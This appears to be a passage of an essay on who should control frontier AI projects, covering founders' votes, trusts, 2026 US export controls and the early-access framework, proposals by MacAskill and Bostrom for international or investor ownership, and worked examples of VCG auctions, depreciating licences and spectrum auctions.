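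Founders' votes meet that standard poorly. A founder may know more than anyone about the technology's risks, but refusing a bid also lets the founder keep a job and a great deal of power. Outsiders can't tell whether a founder refused because of the risks or to keep the job and the power. The votes protect a public purpose well only while the founder shares it.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company and so have less reason to refuse a good bid. It is less clear how they would respond to a dangerous one. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The law does allow the directors they elect to turn down a high price, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the shareholders' money. But it doesn't require them to choose the benefit, and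 ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits after the listing will test Anthropic's commitment.

The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest public purpose and strong formal powers, but most of its directors would be judging a bid for a company whose board they also sit on.

A company that nobody can take over needs another way to replace bad managers. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can each do this through the directors they choose. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him because they had no successor whom the staff would accept. Anthropic's trust has never had to replace the company's managers.

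## Can governments assign control better than markets?

Founders' votes and special shares can keep out a hostile bidder, but they don't protect a firm from a government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

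### Orders to a developer

Anthropic kept its weights, staff and computers throughout. It lost one control right, the power to decide who could use the two models, for less than three weeks. The directive gave rival developers a chance to win Anthropic's customers, but it didn't put a better operator in charge.

The government's reasons are hard to judge. The directive didn't specify the security concerns, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5.

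According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies its computers, but it also develops its own models, so it is not a neutral source. Transformer adds that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and that the administration's bad relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to hurt the company.

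Ten days before the directive, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early access to leading models. Under the framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the National Security Agency and other agencies would build a classified benchmark to decide which models were covered. Participating developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, which the agencies would help choose. The order expressly created no licence requirement. Just Security pointed out that a compulsory system would have needed either an existing law, which the order didn't invoke, or a new one.

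The administration could also use export law to stop a release, and OpenAI had just seen it do so. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on June 26 it released them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. The think tank firmly opposes Trump, but a developer that asks for approval and waits until it gets it is acting as a licence applicant would.

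The administration has kept the rules secret, though it reportedly finished the framework in early August. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article by the same analyst who wrote the think tank's piece, that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework in September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that month, so the review hadn't delayed either company's release for long.

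The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for the leading Chinese open models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that holding back American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. If customers switch to a Chinese model during a delay, the government has moved business to a developer it controls even less.

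An executive order of September 29 did much less than its publicity suggested. It replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) in federal documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The White House accord signed the same day is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and leaves each company's existing directors in charge.

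### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. In February 2026, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both essential to defence and a danger.

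Hegseth carried out the second threat. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The government thus moved part of its business to another developer within days because of a dispute over terms rather than a comparison of the models.

It is unclear whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply a version of Claude without its limits, because that might have required the company to make a new product rather than deliver an existing one sooner. Even if a court had allowed it, the government would have needed Anthropic's engineers to do the work, and they could have resigned.

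Taking over a whole company is harder still. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills under the government's formal control. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't seize the mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer today would probably need a new law.

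Congress could also set conditions for every operator instead of choosing one. The Frontier Act, a July 2026 bill, would make large developers register with the government, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Such a law could make a careless operator improve, though it wouldn't move the project to a better one.

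| Tool | What the government gains | Who runs the project afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A veto over who may use a model | The same developer |
| Early-access framework | An advance look, and a say in who gets the model first | The same developer |
| Defense Production Act | First place in the queue for the company's products | The same developer |
| Frontier Act (proposed) | Safety rules and yearly audits | Any developer that complies |
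| Nationalisation | Every control right | Whomever officials choose |

### Public ownership

A government that owns a project still has to find somebody to run it. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army relied heavily on outside operators. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. So DuPont had much of the day-to-day control but almost no cash-flow rights.

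A national AI project would probably hire an existing developer, because no government has a team of comparable ability. An official would then use their own judgement to choose the developer, possibly with little supervision. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

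Some evidence that governments can get rivals to cooperate comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which people act as states and AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players usually cooperated only after intervention from above, such as nationalisation or a public-private partnership, and deception was common even after they agreed to slow down. Government policy also tended to be slow and reactive. These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as a forecast.

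*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a project owned by several democracies and modelled on Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members would share 15%. Countries that agreed to stop training leading models would share 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would not vote.

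Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of those votes, enough to meet the vote threshold alone. The other founders could then block a major decision only by withholding their consent.

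The project would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. MacAskill's examples of major decisions don't include choosing the contractor, so the United States could apparently make that choice. The project would own the resulting models, but a contractor whose researchers understood them best could still demand better terms later.

MacAskill's plan would restrain the United States with more than votes. Half of the computers would be in other founding countries, all the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, and nobody could decrypt the weights without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would protect control rights without a court, though MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse them. Compared with regulated private firms, the plan's main dangers are slow,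 poor decisions and concentrated power. MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively and has become more hesitant since first writing it.

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model leaves the project in private hands. People, companies and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI developers. The host government would regulate the developers and could block an unsafe product, but would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Powerful investors in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights.

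Bostrom also uses the Gini coefficient to compare how unequally the two systems would spread ownership. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Stock ownership worldwide scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would have nothing. The gap is small, and it reflects inequality in profits more than in control, since some shares may carry far more votes than others.

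The June directive illustrates a weak point in the model. A ban on foreign users doesn't expropriate anyone, but it could destroy much of the value of foreigners' shares. Bostrom's promise would need to define how far regulation can go before it counts as taking the company.

In the version with several developers, ordinary competition and takeovers determine the operator. Bostrom also describes a version with a single favoured company, which could buy its rivals with the help of subsidies and an exemption from antitrust law. Suppose this company could earn 70 from A's project, while B could earn 100. If official support were worth another 40 to the favoured company, it would outbid B by 110 to 100. The government would effectively have decided the sale when it chose which company to support, even though the sale would look like a market decision.

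| Plan | Who chooses the operator | Main check on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| National project | Officials of one country | That country's legislature and courts |
| MacAskill's international project | Probably the United States, which has most of the votes | Other founders' vetoes over the most important uses |
| Bostrom's model with several firms | Investors and customers | Regulation by the host government |
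| Bostrom's model with one firm | Partly the host government, through its support | Shareholders in many countries |

### What would an official have to know?

To choose between A and B, an official needs to know their private values, 60 and 100, and the harm each would do, 10 and 70. Both firms have reasons to overstate what they could achieve and understate their harm. The official also needs current information, since a decision based on last year's models may favour a developer that has fallen behind.

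An official can choose better than the market without knowing these figures exactly. Suppose the true social values are 50 for A and 30 for B, and the official's estimate of each is typically off by 20 in either direction (a standard deviation of 20, with independent errors that follow a bell curve). The official picks A about 76% of the time and loses 4.8 of social value on average, compared with a loss of 20 in a free sale, which always picks B.

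The market does better than the official if the firms are equally dangerous. If B also did only 10 of harm, its social value would be 90. B would always get control in a free sale, as it should, while the same official would choose A about 8% of the time and lose 3.1 on average. The case for letting an official choose therefore depends on the harms being large and very different between firms. If the harms are similar, the government does better to set the same safety rules for both firms and let them trade.

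The strongest reason to give a government a role is that only a government can act on a large scale for people left out of a bargain between A and B. It can also test models against classified threats. But governments mostly answer to their own citizens. The June directive protected American security but hurt every foreign user, and a national project would have the same bias. MacAskill's plan is appealing partly because it would represent more of the people a bad decision might harm.

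Officials may not even serve their own citizens well. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them, because each firm has far more at stake than any one voter. B's extra harm of $60 billion comes to less than $200 per American, while B stands to gain $100 billion if the government gives it the project for free. B can afford to hire many lobbyists, and most of the outsiders will never hear about the decision. In an auction, the winner's payment would at least go to the public, whereas most spending on lobbying produces nothing useful.

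Political favouritism is a separate danger. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving only one party's campaign early access, or blocking one firm's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has reported either event, but secret rules would make both hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also argues that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. It prefers voluntary testing before release.

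Events in 2026 give some support to both defenders and critics of government control. The administration restrained OpenAI as well as Anthropic in June, which suggests that it was worried about a whole class of models and not just retaliating against one company. But it imposed a ban on Anthropic while only making a request of OpenAI, and without published rules, outsiders can't check whether the difference was justified.

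### An auction that charges for harm

A government can avoid some of these problems by choosing the operator through an auction in which each firm does best by bidding honestly, such as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction. Each firm reports what every possible result would be worth to it, including results in which a rival wins. The government chooses the result with the highest total reported value, and each firm pays an amount equal to the loss its participation causes the others.

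Leaving public harm aside for now, suppose the state holds the right to run the project and invites bids from A, B and C. C, the third developer, would lose 60 of its profits if B won.

| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Value to C | 0 | −60 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Firm A wins control, although firm B would earn the most from it. The state sets each firm's payment at what the other two could have got without it, minus what they get now.

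| Firm | Best total for the other two without it | What the other two get when A wins | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, with C in control | 0 | 50 |
| B | 60, with A in control | 60 | 0 |
| C | 100, with B in control | 60 | 40 |

A pays 50 because it keeps the project from going to C. B pays nothing because its bid doesn't change the outcome. C pays 40 even though it doesn't win, because its objection moves the project from B, which would earn 100, to A, which earns 60.

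None of the firms can do better by lying. If B claimed the project was worth 130 to it, B's total would rise to 70 and it would win. But it would have to pay 120 for something worth 100, to cover the 60 that A and C would each lose. If C hid its losses to avoid the payment, B would win and C would lose 60 instead of 40. Exaggerating wouldn't help C either, since its payment depends only on what A and B report.

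The state collects 90 here and needs no subsidy, unlike the coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, because it starts with the right and doesn't have to persuade a private owner to give it up. If A already owned the project, the arrangement would have to leave A at least as well off as keeping it, and a subsidy could again be needed. Real AI projects already have owners, so a government would first have to buy or seize them, or require a new licence to run one.

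C might reasonably object to paying 40 just to avoid having a rival, but it will still take part, because B would win if C stayed away. The auction also ignores how much customers value who gets control. In the earlier version where B's control was worth another 30 to them, B was the best operator, but this auction would still choose A.

The state can correct this by bidding on the public's behalf. Suppose the public would suffer harm of 10 under A, 70 under B and 20 under C, and ignore customers' gains again. The totals become 50 for A, −30 for B and 30 for C. A still wins but now pays 40, which is the 30 that C's control would have been worth to everyone else plus the 10 of harm that A does. C pays nothing, because B would lose even without C's objection.

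Collusion is a serious risk with so few bidders. Suppose A claims the project is worth 100 to it, while C claims that the project is worth nothing to it but that it would lose 100 if B won. A wins and neither firm pays, so together they save 90. The leading developers know each other well enough that they could also use this trick when B is the best operator.

### Information about other people's losses

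The auction works because C knows its own losses and has a reason to report them truthfully. The state lacks comparable knowledge when it bids for the public, since B knows far more than anyone else about how dangerous B would be. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved more generally in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001) that if a firm's private information has several parts and bears on what others gain or lose, then except in special cases no system of payments based on firms' reports can always choose the best operator.

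Suppose only A and B are competing, and control by A would be worth 50 to society. B would earn 100, but it may be careful and cause 10 of harm, or reckless and cause 70. A careful B would be worth 90 to society and should win, while a reckless B would be worth 30 and should lose to A. The two types differ only in the harm they do to others, so winning is worth the same to both, and any price or other terms that attract a careful B will also attract a reckless one. If the state asks, B will say it is careful either way.

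Claudio Mezzetti showed in 2004 that efficient choices become possible again if some payments are made after the parties have experienced their gains and losses. A reckless B would then expect to pay much more than a careful one. This is close to making operators liable for accidents, and it has the same weakness when a firm can't pay the full amount. Safety audits before the auction would help more with rare catastrophes, because the state would no longer have to rely on what B reports.

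### Licences with a standing price

An auction gives control to the best operator at the time of the sale, but in AI the best operator may soon change. *Depreciating Licenses* (2022), by Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang, proposes a remedy designed for rights such as radio frequencies and fishing. The holder of a licence regularly names a price at which it must sell the licence to any buyer, and pays the state a percentage of that price as a fee. A higher price makes a forced sale less likely but raises the fee.

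In a simple example, A values its licence at 60, and one possible buyer has a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If A names a price *p* and the fee is a share *f* of that price, A can expect

*p*(100 − *p*)/100 + 60*p*/100 − *f·p*.

The first term is the income from a sale, the second is the value of keeping the licence, and the third is the fee. A does best by naming 80 − 50*f*.

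| Fee | Price A names | Worthwhile sales that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Half |
| 20% | 70 | A quarter |
| 40% | 60 | None |
| 60% | 50 | None, but some buyers value the licence less than A does |

With the right fee, the holder names a price equal to what control is worth to it, and nobody has to negotiate. Unlike landowners in Georgia, the holder can't hold out for more than that price.

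The fee also discourages investment. Suppose A can spend 9 on an improvement that would make the project worth 10 more to any owner, and would then raise its price by 10. With a fee of 20%, A would pay 2 more to the state and keep only 8, less than the improvement cost, so it wouldn't make the improvement. With a fee of 5%, it would keep 9.5 and go ahead. A small fee deters only improvements that are barely worthwhile, but it also corrects only part of the holder's overpricing. An annual fee takes more from improvements that last longer.

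Weyl and Zhang's licences suit an AI project less well than a radio frequency. A can hand over a licence immediately, but it can't hand over its researchers, and it could keep what it had learned from the weights. A rival could also force a sale just to close the project. And because the project goes to whoever would pay most, B could take it from A at 60 without paying for the extra 60 of public harm. The licences might work better for something firms can pass on intact, such as the right to use a large electricity supply for a data centre.

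### What spectrum auctions achieved

The best evidence on government auctions comes from the US Federal Communications Commission, which replaced its lotteries for radio spectrum licences with auctions in July 1994. It sold many licences at once over several rounds, and bidding stayed open on all of them until nobody raised an offer. A phone company could therefore see what licences for neighbouring areas would cost and change its plans as prices moved. The auctions have raised more than $230 billion, and most of the important licences went to companies that used them to build networks.

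For most of the first decade of its auctions, the commission limited how much spectrum one carrier could have in an area, no matter how much it bid. This guarded against the pre-emptive buying that Gilbert and Newbery described.

The worst failure came in 1996, when the commission reserved a block of licences for smaller firms and let them pay in instalments. A new company, NextWave, promised about $4.7 billion for 63 licences and then went bankrupt. It fought the commission over the licences until it won in the Supreme Court in 2003, and much of the spectrum lay unused for years. Paying in instalments had encouraged firms to gamble, because they could default if prices fell.

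The boundaries of the licences also mattered, and good bidding rules didn't make up for drawing them badly. Jeremy Fox and Patrick Bajari estimated in 2013 that selling four large regional licences in that auction, instead of hundreds of small ones, would have raised the value of the result by 48%.

In 2016 and 2017 the commission solved a problem more like the one in AI, because private owners already had the rights. It paid 175 television stations about $10 billion to give up their frequencies and sold the freed spectrum to phone companies and others for $19.8 billion. Congress had let it move the remaining stations to new channels, so no single station could block the plan by refusing to sell. The plan depended on that power, which worked because a station can broadcast much the same programmes on another channel. A government couldn't move an AI developer's researchers in the same way.
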